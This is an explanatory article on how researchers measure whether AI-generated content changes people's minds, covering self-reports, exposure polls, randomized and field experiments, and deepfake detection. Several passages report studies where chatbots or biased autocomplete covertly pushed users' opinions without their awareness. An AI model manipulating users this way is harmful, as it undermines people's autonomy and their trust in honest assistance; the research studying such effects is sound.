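# Measuring the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Content: Self-Reports, Exposure Estimates, Experiments and Field Studies

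## What would show that AI-generated content changed someone's mind?

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model produces. Research on its persuasive effect deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can write a political message on request or argue a point for as long as the reader keeps replying. Governments, campaigners and AI developers want to know how much this content changes opinions. A firm or state that controlled a popular chatbot might use it to shift the beliefs of millions of people, and almost anyone can now produce propaganda cheaply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report* and found many laboratory studies in which AI systems changed people's beliefs, but only limited evidence on how well they do this outside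 the laboratory.

Researchers use four kinds of evidence to answer this question. Some ask people what influenced them, and some estimate how much AI-generated content people come across. Others run randomized experiments, usually inside an online questionnaire with paid participants (a survey experiment). A few study people who use AI in their ordinary lives. The choice of method matters a good deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks in which a chatbot slipped arguments into conversations about other things.

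### Persuasion as a causal effect

Content has persuaded someone if their attitude after encountering it differs from the one they would have held without it. Social scientists usually express causal claims like this as comparisons between potential outcomes. *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, illustrates the idea with a woman who takes an aspirin and has a mild headache. Without the aspirin, she would have had a bad one. The aspirin's effect is the difference between the two headaches, but she only experiences one of them.

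Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, apply the same reasoning to opinions. *Y*(1) is the attitude a person would express after seeing the content, and *Y*(0) is the attitude they would express at the same moment if they hadn't seen it. The effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Suppose Anna reads a chatbot's case for a new tram line and then rates her support at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If she would have said 50 without reading it, the effect is 10 points. If she would have said 60 anyway, the effect is zero, even if she admired the argument. And if she was already at 60, but a scandal at the tram company would have lowered her support to 50 that week had she not read the text, the effect is 10 points even though her rating didn't change.

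This obstacle is usually called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, a name from Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Nobody can observe both outcomes for Anna, or for anyone else, because each person has either read the text or not.

Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. In persuasion research the choice of alternative can change the conclusion, so a claim that AI persuades people should say what it is being compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 5,200 people to one of several conditions. Some talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the same policy, and some watched a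 video on an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher raised it by 0.349. The chatbot changed minds, but there is no sign that it changed more than the teacher's video did.

### Where the missing attitude comes from

One of the two attitudes is always missing, so researchers need a substitute for it. The methods differ mainly in where that substitute comes from.

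When pollsters ask "did this change your mind?", respondents have to imagine what they would have thought otherwise. Some hypotheticals like this are easy. Graham and Coppock give the example of a skydiver who lands safely, where anyone can guess what would have happened without a parachute. It is harder for people to judge what their attitudes would have been. In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely". To answer the question as asked, voters had to compare their current view with the one they would have held if the story had never broken. Graham and Coppock suspect that many of the 29% skipped this comparison and simply reported that they supported Moore.

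A researcher can instead measure the attitude beforehand and use that answer in place of the one the participant would have given without seeing the content. Holland classes this among the solutions that assume stability, meaning that the attitude would otherwise have stayed the same and that the first measurement did not affect the second. This assumption is reasonable when testing a light switch, because a room rarely lights up on its own, but not when measuring attitudes over eight weeks of an election campaign. Even within ten minutes, a participant may change an answer because being asked again suggests that the researcher hopes for a change.

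Random assignment removes the need to assume stability. When chance determines who sees the content, the people who don't see it are, on average, like those who do, so their attitudes can be used to estimate what the other group would have thought without it. In Holland's terms, the average effect equals the average of *Y*(1) minus the average of *Y*(0), and the two averages can come from different people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked nearly 77,000 British adults for their views before and after a conversation with a chatbot. They estimated persuasion as the difference in *later* answers between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who had none, using the earlier answers only to make the estimate more precise.

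The result of such an experiment describes a group. It can show that a text changed some participants' minds, but it can't identify those participants. The average effect can also be zero even though many people changed their minds, if they moved in opposite directions and their shifts cancelled out.

A field experiment applies the same logic to people who encounter the content during ordinary activity. Velez and colleagues randomly gave some users of a chatbot platform an assistant instructed to argue against the user's view on one economic policy, and gave other users the same assistant without those instructions. Researchers who study ordinary use without random assignment need another comparison group, perhaps people who chose not to use a chatbot, but those people may have held different views to begin with.

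Estimates of exposure to AI-generated content don't measure whether it changed anyone's attitudes. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. That figure helps show how common such material is, but it would be the same whether the material had changed nobody's mind or many people's. Ratings of how persuasive a message *seems* don't measure attitude change either, and Chen and colleagues note that these ratings rarely correlate with the message's actual effect.

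### Who works out the cause, and what the researcher records

Most experiments also rely on self-reports, though people often contrast the two. Bengio and colleagues say the usual study records people's self-reported agreement with a statement before and after they see AI-generated content. In a randomized version, participants report their present view, and researchers use random assignment to work out whether the content caused it. It therefore helps to ask separately who works out the cause and what the researcher records.

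| | The researcher records a stated attitude | The researcher records an act |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent works out the cause | Anna says whether the chatbot changed her view of the tram line | Anna signs a petition for the line and says whether the chatbot led her to |
| Random assignment settles the cause | Support for the line, compared between groups | Signatures on the petition, compared between groups |

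Most experiments on AI persuasion belong in the lower left cell. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also covers the lower right. After the conversation, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address, and only those who completed every step counted as signers. In the second of its two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers both columns. One of its studies compared AI with professional fundraisers at changing attitudes, and another compared them at getting people to give real money to charity.

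Separating the questions shows which criticism applies to which study. If people have poor insight into why they hold a view, that weakens only the evidence in the upper row. If people shade their answers to please a researcher, or give answers they don't act on, that weakens the evidence in the whole left column, including the largest randomized experiments.

### Effect sizes in an invented experiment

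Researchers report effects in several units, and a small made-up data set shows how these relate. A researcher has the email addresses of 200 people and picks 100 at random to receive an AI-written message in favour of the tram line. The other 100 receive nothing. Sixty of the first hundred open the message and forty never do. A week later all 200 people rate their support from 0 to 100, with these averages:

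| | People who would open the message (60) | People who would not (40) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the message | 62 | 47 | 56 |
| Sent nothing | 52 | 47 | 50 |

In the bottom row a real researcher would see only the 50, because nobody in that group had a message to open.

The *intent-to-treat effect* is the difference between the two whole groups, 56 − 50 = 6 points. It includes the forty people the message never reached, so it measures the effect of sending the message.

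To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD. They may also sort people into supporters and everyone else. Suppose 48 of the hundred people sent the message support the line, compared with 40 of the other hundred. The effect is 8 *percentage points*. This is a net figure, so the message might have won over eight people and put off none, or won over twenty and put off twelve.

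There is no fixed rate for converting one unit into another, because the change in the number of supporters depends on how many people were near the dividing line between support and opposition. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers recast one question as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points.

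The term "percentage point" is easy to misread. Hackenburg and colleagues used it in the 2025 experiments for points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, so their average effect of 9.4 corresponds to the 6 in the invented example, not the 8, and does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. A table of experiments in the review by Bengio and colleagues lists a 12-point effect on policy opinions in the same column as a 40-point rise in an error rate. The studies can't be ranked by that column because these figures measure different things.

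Two hundred people are also too few to estimate the effect precisely. They were assigned to groups at random, and a *95% confidence interval* shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. For the 6-point effect, the interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9. This includes zero, so the data do not rule out that the message had no effect. With 2,000 people and the same averages and spread, the interval would run from 3.8 to 8.2.

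The *complier effect* is the message's average effect on the people who opened it. If an unopened message has no influence (statisticians call this the exclusion restriction), the forty non-openers contribute nothing to the 6-point gap. The whole gap then comes from the 60% who opened the message, so the effect on them is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points. Comparing openers with non-openers in the group that was sent the message gives 62 − 47 = 15 points, but this is misleading because the openers were keener on trams to begin with, as the bottom row shows. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* works through the same step with an overall effect of 40 and 80% compliers, which gives 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The exclusion restriction can fail. For example, a subject line that made the case for trams might sway people who never opened the email.

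Velez and colleagues made this calculation for their covert chatbot, which had an intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD. Assignment to it raised the share of people who received at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points, which gives a complier effect of 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136. Dividing by about a half roughly doubled both the estimate and the width of the interval. A complier effect also doesn't measure what would happen if everyone had to read the message, because people who would never open it may respond differently.

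### From exposure to action

A changed rating is one step in a longer process. A person has to come across the content (exposure), take it in (attention), arrive at a different view (attitude change), keep that view (persistence) and act on it (action). Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, reduce the early steps to reception and acceptance, where a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They argue that most research on AI has examined only acceptance, because experimenters guarantee reception by paying people to take part and showing them the message.

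Losses at each step of the chain multiply. Suppose a campaign reaches one resident in ten with the tram message, 60% of those people open it, those who open it move by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of that movement remains a month later. The average effect across the town is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.24 points. The 40% is a realistic guess. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that somewhat more of their chatbot's effect remained, about 57% after five weeks (0.206 scale points, down from 0.363).

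AI-generated content can change what people do without changing their minds. Someone who already wanted the tram line may sign a petition because a chatbot brought it up. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a changed attitude, and the chatbot may have had an effect even if the person's attitude stayed the same.

| Method | Exposure | Attention | Attitude change | Persistence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
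| Self-report survey | As the respondent remembers it | As the respondent remembers it | As the respondent judges it | Seldom | As the respondent remembers it |
| Exposure estimate | Yes | Seldom | No | No | No |
| Survey experiment | Fixed by the researcher | Encouraged by payment and instructions | Yes | Only with a follow-up | Only if the researcher records an act |
| Field experiment | Yes | In part | Yes | Only with repeated surveys | Only if the researcher records an act |

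Field experiments let researchers observe the most links, though seldom under wholly ordinary conditions. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week with the chatbot, which probably gave it more chances to argue than it would have in ordinary use.

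## Can people tell how much AI content has influenced them?

The easiest way to find out whether a chatbot changed someone's mind is to ask them. Pollsters already ask people whether news events changed their views. Graham and Coppock counted nearly 200 questions about attitude change in American polls from 2017 and 2018, and knew of no research that had tested whether people answer such questions accurately. They tested this themselves, using randomized experiments as the benchmark. Their examples come from ordinary politics, but researchers studying chatbots and writing assistants now ask the same kind of question.

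### Answering a different question

In the Alabama poll about Roy Moore, 38% of voters said the accusations of sexual misconduct against underage girls made them less likely to vote for him, while 29% said more likely. Among evangelical Christians, "more likely" was the more common answer of the two. Taken literally, these answers mean that the accusations gained Moore votes in that group.

Graham and Coppock attribute this to *response substitution*, in which people answer the question they would like to have been asked. In an example they borrow, a diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible because the form has no other place to complain. Similarly, a voter who backs Moore whatever the newspapers print can only say so by ticking "more likely", and one who would never have voted for him ticks "less likely". Both report their level of support, *Y*(1),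 although the pollster asked about the change, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

Some commentators at the time read the 29% as support *despite* the scandal. That is probably closer to what the voters meant, but on this reading the poll doesn't measure the scandal's effect.

If people are substituting their overall view for an answer about change, they should report less change once they have had a chance to state that view. Graham and Coppock tested this by randomly assigning some participants to rate their support first. One of their cases was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats who were asked directly, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, compared with 63% of those who had rated their support first. But among Republicans, the share saying "less likely" rose from 24% to 38% when they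 rated their support first. Each group had only 37 to 53 people.

The original appendix swaps the headings for "less" and "no change" in the Cornish percentages. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* corrects this and three smaller errors, none of which alters the conclusions. Across all the topics tested, rating support first cut the share of people reporting any change by about 10 percentage points. The corrected reductions are 13.5 points for Democrats, 7.9 for Republicans and 2.2 for independents. That pattern fits the explanation, since partisans have more of an opinion to express.

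### Imagining the other attitude

Graham and Coppock recommend a different format, the *counterfactual question*. Respondents first state their current attitude, *Y*(1), then guess what it would be if they didn't know the information, *G*(0). The estimated effect is *Y*(1) − *G*(0), which equals the true effect only if the guess is right.

The researchers tried this in late 2019 with a survey about impeaching Donald Trump, which drew 4,034 responses. Participants rated their support for impeachment, then said what they would have answered if they hadn't known that Trump withheld military aid to Ukraine while pressing its president to investigate the Biden family. About 72% gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. People evidently understood the task, but this survey couldn't show whether they guessed accurately, because the news had already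 reached almost everyone.

For a benchmark, the researchers needed information that few participants had met before. They used ten such items, including the accusation against Cornish. One group took part in an ordinary randomized experiment, in which half of them read the item before everyone gave their attitude. Next, each half answered again as if it had been in the other's position. A separate random group got the ordinary "more or less likely" question. For Cornish the three methods gave these results, with changes in support on a seven-point scale:

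| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, share answering "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Counterfactual question, change in support | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomized comparison, change in support | 0.02 | −2.01 |

In the experiment, the accusation lowered support for Cornish by two points among Republicans and had no detectable effect among Democrats, perhaps because few Democrats would have supported him anyway. Answers to the direct question suggested that it hurt him among Democrats and did little harm among Republicans. Answers to the counterfactual question implied a loss among Republicans about half as large as the one in the experiment, and a loss among Democrats that the experiment did not find.

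With ten items and two parties, there were 20 such comparisons. The direct question gave an effect in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them, and the counterfactual question did so in 3. The article dismissed those three on the ground that none of the estimates involved differed clearly from zero, but according to the errata, that is true of only two. In the third, the Cornish result for Democrats, the confidence interval for the counterfactual estimate runs from −0.71 to −0.27, which excludes zero.

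The direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, so it was about as informative about direction as a coin toss, which would get ten wrong on average. Several of the true effects were probably close to zero as well, so the sign of the experimental estimate was itself partly luck. It is fairer to test the counterfactual question on the size of the effect. In 6 of the 20 comparisons, its estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would explain.

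Later work on Trump's legal troubles suggests the same. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) describes polls in which Republicans said his federal indictment over classified documents increased their support for him and Democrats said the opposite. After his criminal conviction in New York in May 2024, YouGov (2024) found that 7% of registered voters said it had led them to rethink their vote, but cautioned that question wording significantly affects such results.

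The conviction also allowed a stricter test, because YouGov was partway through interviewing a panel of about 6,000 people when the jury announced its verdict. Researchers could compare those who answered just before the verdict with those who answered just after. Among people who had backed Trump four weeks earlier, support was 1.5 percentage points higher after the verdict than before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet about 60% of these supporters said the conviction had made them much more likely to vote for him.

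The counterfactual question did badly here too. In the previous round, about 10% of Trump's supporters had said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. After the conviction, these supporters deserted him no faster than before. Their answers in earlier rounds show that they had been lukewarm all along. Even when a question asks about two separate situations, people can answer by reporting how strongly they feel.

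This may be an unfair test of the counterfactual question, for two reasons. These voters were forecasting, which may be harder than looking back. The question also compares a conviction with an acquittal, whereas the before-and-after comparison starts when many people already expected a conviction and may have taken it into account. But the researchers found no drop even among supporters who had not expected a conviction, so expectations don't seem to explain the gap.

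### Influence that people deny

Partisans in these polls claimed influence that experiments could not find, whereas research on AI writing tools has found influence that people did not report. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances*, based on two online experiments with a total of 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in some detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

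In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. Some wrote unaided. Others used an editor in which the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, suggested continuations of about 24 words that they could accept with the tab key. A third group saw the model's arguments as a list before writing, which helps separate the effect of the tool from that of the arguments. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion on testing and on several unrelated topics that disguised the study's purpose.

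On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The tool also moved opinions more than the list did. The second experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,097 people write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who used the tool again moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

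A majority of participants who saw the AI's slanted suggestions called it reasonable and balanced, and most said they completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The awareness question about slant is more informative than the one about influence, because its answers can be checked. The researchers built the slant into the suggestions, so participants who thought they were balanced were mistaken. But the experiment measures influence only as a group average, so it can't show whether any one person was influenced. Perhaps a quarter of participants moved by two points and the rest truthfully denied being influenced. Comparing only the deniers with the control group wouldn't show whether their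 denials were true, because people who deny influence may have held different opinions to begin with.

According to Dolan, about 30% of users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, yet their views shifted too. That suggests reading the suggestions was enough to influence them, but this evidence has the same problem, because people who turn down every suggestion are a self-selected group.

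Still, there are good reasons to expect people to miss this kind of influence. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible mechanisms, including one in which people infer what they think from what they have just written. An opinion formed this way would feel like their own because they drew it from their own essay. People may also forget that their opinion changed. Graham and Coppock cite research showing that people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were.

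The researchers expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. In the second experiment, they warned some participants beforehand and debriefed others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Naaman describes this result in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Other warnings have worked better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2,144 Americans argued with ChatGPT about economic policy. The researchers told some of them beforehand that the model had learned from data skewed towards the other party's sources, and this warning made the chatbot less persuasive. These participants had a partisan reason to resist and were openly arguing with the chatbot. Neither is true of someone accepting autocomplete suggestions, who may find it hard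 to act on a general warning when each suggestion looks reasonable.

### Inferring awareness from other answers

Some researchers draw conclusions about awareness without asking about it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for a lower rating if the first had been above 5 and a higher one if it had been below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

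Ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued, falling from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 when it argued for leniency and rising from 3.19 to 4.44 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the 47 people who answered again averaged 6.81 and 4.67 on the same acts. The paper describes the effect as growing over time, but neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant. Ratings in the neutral rounds barely changed.

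In this design, *regression to the mean* can look like persuasion. Someone who rates an act unusually high once will tend to give a more typical rating the next time, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot always argued against the first rating, this drift goes in the same direction as persuasion would. The neutral rounds are only a partial check, since their ratings started near the middle of the scale, where drift in opposite directions cancels out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out this explanation.

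They also conclude that participants "remained unaware of the persuasive intent". Their evidence is that participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but nobody asked them whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. People can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it, and it isn't clear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that asks whether you prefer cats. The lack of a significant difference among 53 people is also weak evidence that no difference exists. Participants may well have been unaware, but the study does not establish it.

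Participants rated the two chatbots about equally convincing, although only one of them changed people's moral judgements.

### What a feeling of influence can reveal

The Talk2AI project uses self-reports as its outcome measure. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with one of four language models. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics in all four conversations. After each conversation, they rated how strong they found their own initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the chatbot seemed.

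People who began highly convinced of their own arguments mostly stayed that way for four weeks. Their reports of opinion change varied more, and many said a conversation had changed their views considerably, giving scores between 60 and 90 on a 100-point slider. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that someone may feel the force of an argument and still keep their position. They advise reading the opinion-change score as a "subjective sense of having been influenced" and not as a direct measure of lasting change in belief.

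That advice fits poorly with the paper's title. The study randomly assigned people to different models but had no group without AI, so it can compare chatbots but cannot estimate how much any of them persuaded people. The claim about "susceptible" people rests on statistical models that predict the scores from personality and background. Trust in language models was the best predictor of reported opinion change. Trusting people may have been easier to persuade, but they may equally have been more willing to credit a machine, or have used the slider to say that they liked the conversation, which would be response substitution again. Trust also predicted how human the chatbot seemed, as one would expect if general goodwill towards AI influenced several of the answers.

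The study is more useful as evidence of who feels that a chatbot has influenced them and how steady that feeling is from week to week. People who feel that a chatbot has taught them something may go back to it, so a developer or regulator could have good reason to track the feeling, even though it cannot show which chatbot changes the most minds.

### Does a message that seems persuasive persuade?

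Ratings of a message raise a similar difficulty. Participants rate how convincing, effective or appealing a text is, which researchers call *perceived persuasiveness* or *perceived message effectiveness*. These ratings are cheap to collect, need no control group and show clear differences even in small samples.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human advertisements for a fictional phone. In the larger study, 800 Americans each saw an AI advertisement and a human one side by side and chose the one they preferred. They chose the AI version 59.1% of the time, a result described in the paper's subtitle as "persuasion superiority". The AI version's lead was widest when the advertisements appealed to authority (63.0%) or to the phone's popularity (62.5%), and it nearly disappeared when they stressed scarcity (51.5%).

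The study measured preference. Nobody bought a phone, and every group saw an advertisement, so the result can't show whether either version raised demand. Participants explained their choices by calling the AI advertisements "professional" or "inspiring", but a person can find an advertisement inspiring without wanting the product. The pictures differed as well as the words, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of AI-written text.

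An earlier experiment in the same paper came a little closer to measuring persuasion. In it, 400 people each saw one phone advertisement and said how likely they were to buy the phone. Among people whose personality matched the intended audience, AI and human texts did not differ significantly on this or the other two ratings. Their answers about buying are still only stated intentions, and the experiment had no comparison group that saw no advertisement.

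People's ratings of persuasiveness are a weak guide to which of two messages persuades more. In a 2018 review, communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared 151 pairs of messages for which studies had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message rated higher was also the more persuasive one in 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Asking people how much they learned may work better. In some AI experiments, their answers tracked the effect on their attitudes, though not on their actions.

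Professional experience seems to add little to people's ability to predict what persuades. In *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public* (2024), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues report that people who work in politics did barely better than chance at predicting which campaign messages had done best in survey experiments. The practitioners also did not do meaningfully better than members of the public once the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate such effects.

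One of the researchers in Meguellati and colleagues' study, a computer scientist without training in advertising, picked the AI advertisements from the output of three models by subjective appeal. Meguellati and colleagues argue that their result is therefore a lower bound, because a professional would have chosen better. A professional might well have picked advertisements that people liked more, but the evidence on practitioners gives little reason to think those advertisements would have sold more phones.

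### Other people's minds

Surveys sometimes ask how much AI-generated content affects other people, and respondents tend to give higher answers than they do about themselves. People generally expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves, a pattern the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the *third-person effect* in 1983.

The pattern shows that some of these estimates are wrong, but not which ones. Suppose 100 residents read the message about the tram line, and each says it moved them by 2 points and the average resident by 10. Averaged over the group, both answers estimate the message's average effect on those 100 people, which can't be both 2 and 10. People may be underestimating the effect on themselves, overestimating the effect on their neighbours, or both. Only a comparison with residents who didn't read the message can show which.

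A poll in which most people say that AI propaganda sways other voters but not themselves is therefore poor evidence of how much the propaganda influences people. It may be good evidence of how people will react politically, since those who believe that others are easily led may support restrictions on AI content or lose confidence in an election result, whether or not the content has changed any votes.

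### What to ask people instead

People sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how much they have been influenced. Trump's supporters reported a surge of enthusiasm that did not appear in the panel data, while users of biased autocomplete denied an influence that was clear in the group average. Even on a single question, Democrats overstated the damage to Cornish and Republicans understated it. The size and direction of the error depend on the person, the topic and the wording, so researchers have no general way to convert reported influence into actual influence.

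Self-reports work better for things respondents can know. People can say whether they trust a chatbot, found its suggestions balanced and believe it changed their minds. They can also say whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them, which researchers would want to know when studying covert uses such as the chatbot that Velez and colleagues studied.

A comparison group helps show whether people have detected an AI's attempt to persuade them. Suppose 30% of people who used a covertly persuasive chatbot say it was pushing an agenda, but 25% of people who used an ordinary chatbot say the same. Only the difference of 5 percentage points reflects anything the persuasive chatbot did. The rest is suspicion that people would have voiced about any chatbot.

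## How much AI-generated persuasion do people encounter?

Any claim about how AI affects an electorate needs some estimate of how many people encounter AI-generated content. Researchers can ask people what they have seen, count the AI-generated items in circulation, or analyse the logs that platforms and chatbot companies keep. Suspicion affects people's answers when pollsters ask whether they have come across such content.

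### The Demos poll

In spring 2026 the British think tank Demos commissioned a poll on political deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings and videos of people. The polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May, the week before local elections in England and parliamentary elections in Scotland and Wales (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*). Thirty per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated video, audio clip or image of a candidate or politician online in the previous month. Cooke (2026), in *The Independent*, reported this as around 16.5 million adults who "saw political deepfakes".

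The 16.5 million is 30% of roughly 55 million adults. With a sample of this size, random sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 15.4 to 17.6 million. A more serious problem is treating everyone who said they had seen a deepfake as having seen one. Lepper (2026) does the same in the headline *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*. Another 39% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake, so only about three in ten said they had not.

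The question was also broad enough to include satire, campaign material with an AI label and politicians who weren't standing for election. Respondents most often named Donald Trump (45%), ahead of Keir Starmer (36%) and Nigel Farage (27%). Those percentages presumably refer to people who had seen a deepfake, since only 30% of the sample had seen any. Many of the 16.5 million may therefore have seen deepfakes of Trump that had nothing to do with their local council.

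### Could the respondents have known?

People can only report AI-generated content accurately if they recognise it. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a Utah Valley University report published in June 2026, Amacher, Banner and colleagues tested whether 632 Americans could recognise deepfakes. Participants said how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, then watched one of four videos chosen at random. Two videos argued for the measure and two against, and each pair contained one real video and one deepfake that students had made with publicly available tools. After participants had rated the video, the researchers told them for the first time that it might be AI-generated and asked them to judge it on a scale from "definitely deepfake" to "definitely real", with "unsure" in the middle.

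Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% took it for real. Polls can understate exposure because people miss deepfakes like this, but mistaking real videos for fakes has the opposite effect. Across all 632 participants, 19.3% of the verdicts were "deepfake". That is higher than the 16.4% among people who had watched one, so the rate must have been higher still among those who had watched a real video. If the two groups were equal in size, it was 2 × 19.3 − 16.4 = 22.2%. The gap of about six percentage points could be due to chance, but there is no sign that participants could tell the two kinds of video apart.

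A standard formula shows what such errors do to a poll:

reported share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The *true share* is the proportion of people who have encountered a deepfake. The *hit rate* is the proportion of those people who say they have, and the *false-alarm rate* is the proportion of everyone else who wrongly say they have. The table compares the rates from Utah Valley with those of a hypothetical public that is better at recognizing deepfakes.

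| True share | Reported share with the Utah Valley rates (hits 16.4%, false alarms 22.2%) | Reported share with a perceptive public (hits 80%, false alarms 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 21.6% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 19.3% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 16.4% | 80.0% |

With the Utah Valley rates, the share of people who report having seen a deepfake falls by six points as the true share rises from 0% to 100%. A pollster could hardly tell a country without deepfakes from one where half the population had seen them. Counting only confident respondents wouldn't help, because among people who had watched a deepfake and felt very or extremely confident in their judgment, 58% were wrong and 16% were right.

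No true share in the second column produces the 30% that Demos found, so the respondents to that poll must have had different error rates. This is unsurprising because the small study asked people to judge a single video straight after watching it, whereas the poll asked them to remember a month of scrolling. Over a month, false alarms can add up. If someone has a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting each genuine political clip and watches 36 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, assuming the mistakes are independent. If everyone were like this, the poll would find about 30% even if there were no deepfakes.

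Some AI-generated political content, however, is easy to recognise. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes an American advertisement in which an AI-generated version of the Texas Democrat James Talarico, wearing a dress, sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Few viewers would mistake it for real footage. The Demos figure may reasonably indicate how many people noticed content like this, but it is a poor guide to how many encountered realistic fakes.

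The measure Amacher and colleagues used can't support their other conclusion, that deepfakes influenced voters as effectively as real videos. They took the absolute difference between each participant's voting intention before and after the video, so a move in either direction counted as influence. If a video had no effect, but half the participants happened to answer one point higher the second time and half one point lower, the average change would be zero but the average absolute change would be one point. A real video and a deepfake that both had no effect would therefore get the same score. Since every participant watched a video, there is no untreated group whose drift the researchers could subtract.

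The experiment could still yield a proper estimate, because participants were randomly assigned to see a video for or against the housing measure. The researchers could compare the final votes of people who saw the deepfake for the measure with those of people who saw the deepfake against it, which would estimate the effect of one relative to the other. They could then do the same with the real videos.

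### Counting AI-generated items

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, monitored the same elections that Demos asked about. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that the charity's staff wrote more than 15 fact checks in five weeks, and it mentions only a few cases of AI-generated imagery. They included a fake picture of Sarah Pochin, a Reform UK MP, and a fake video of voters in the street backing Reform and another party, Restore. A candidate in Glasgow had also shared two AI-generated videos, labelled "illustrative", of himself meeting voters and speaking at rallies. The charity's biggest investigation of the campaign was into misleading bar charts in local leaflets.

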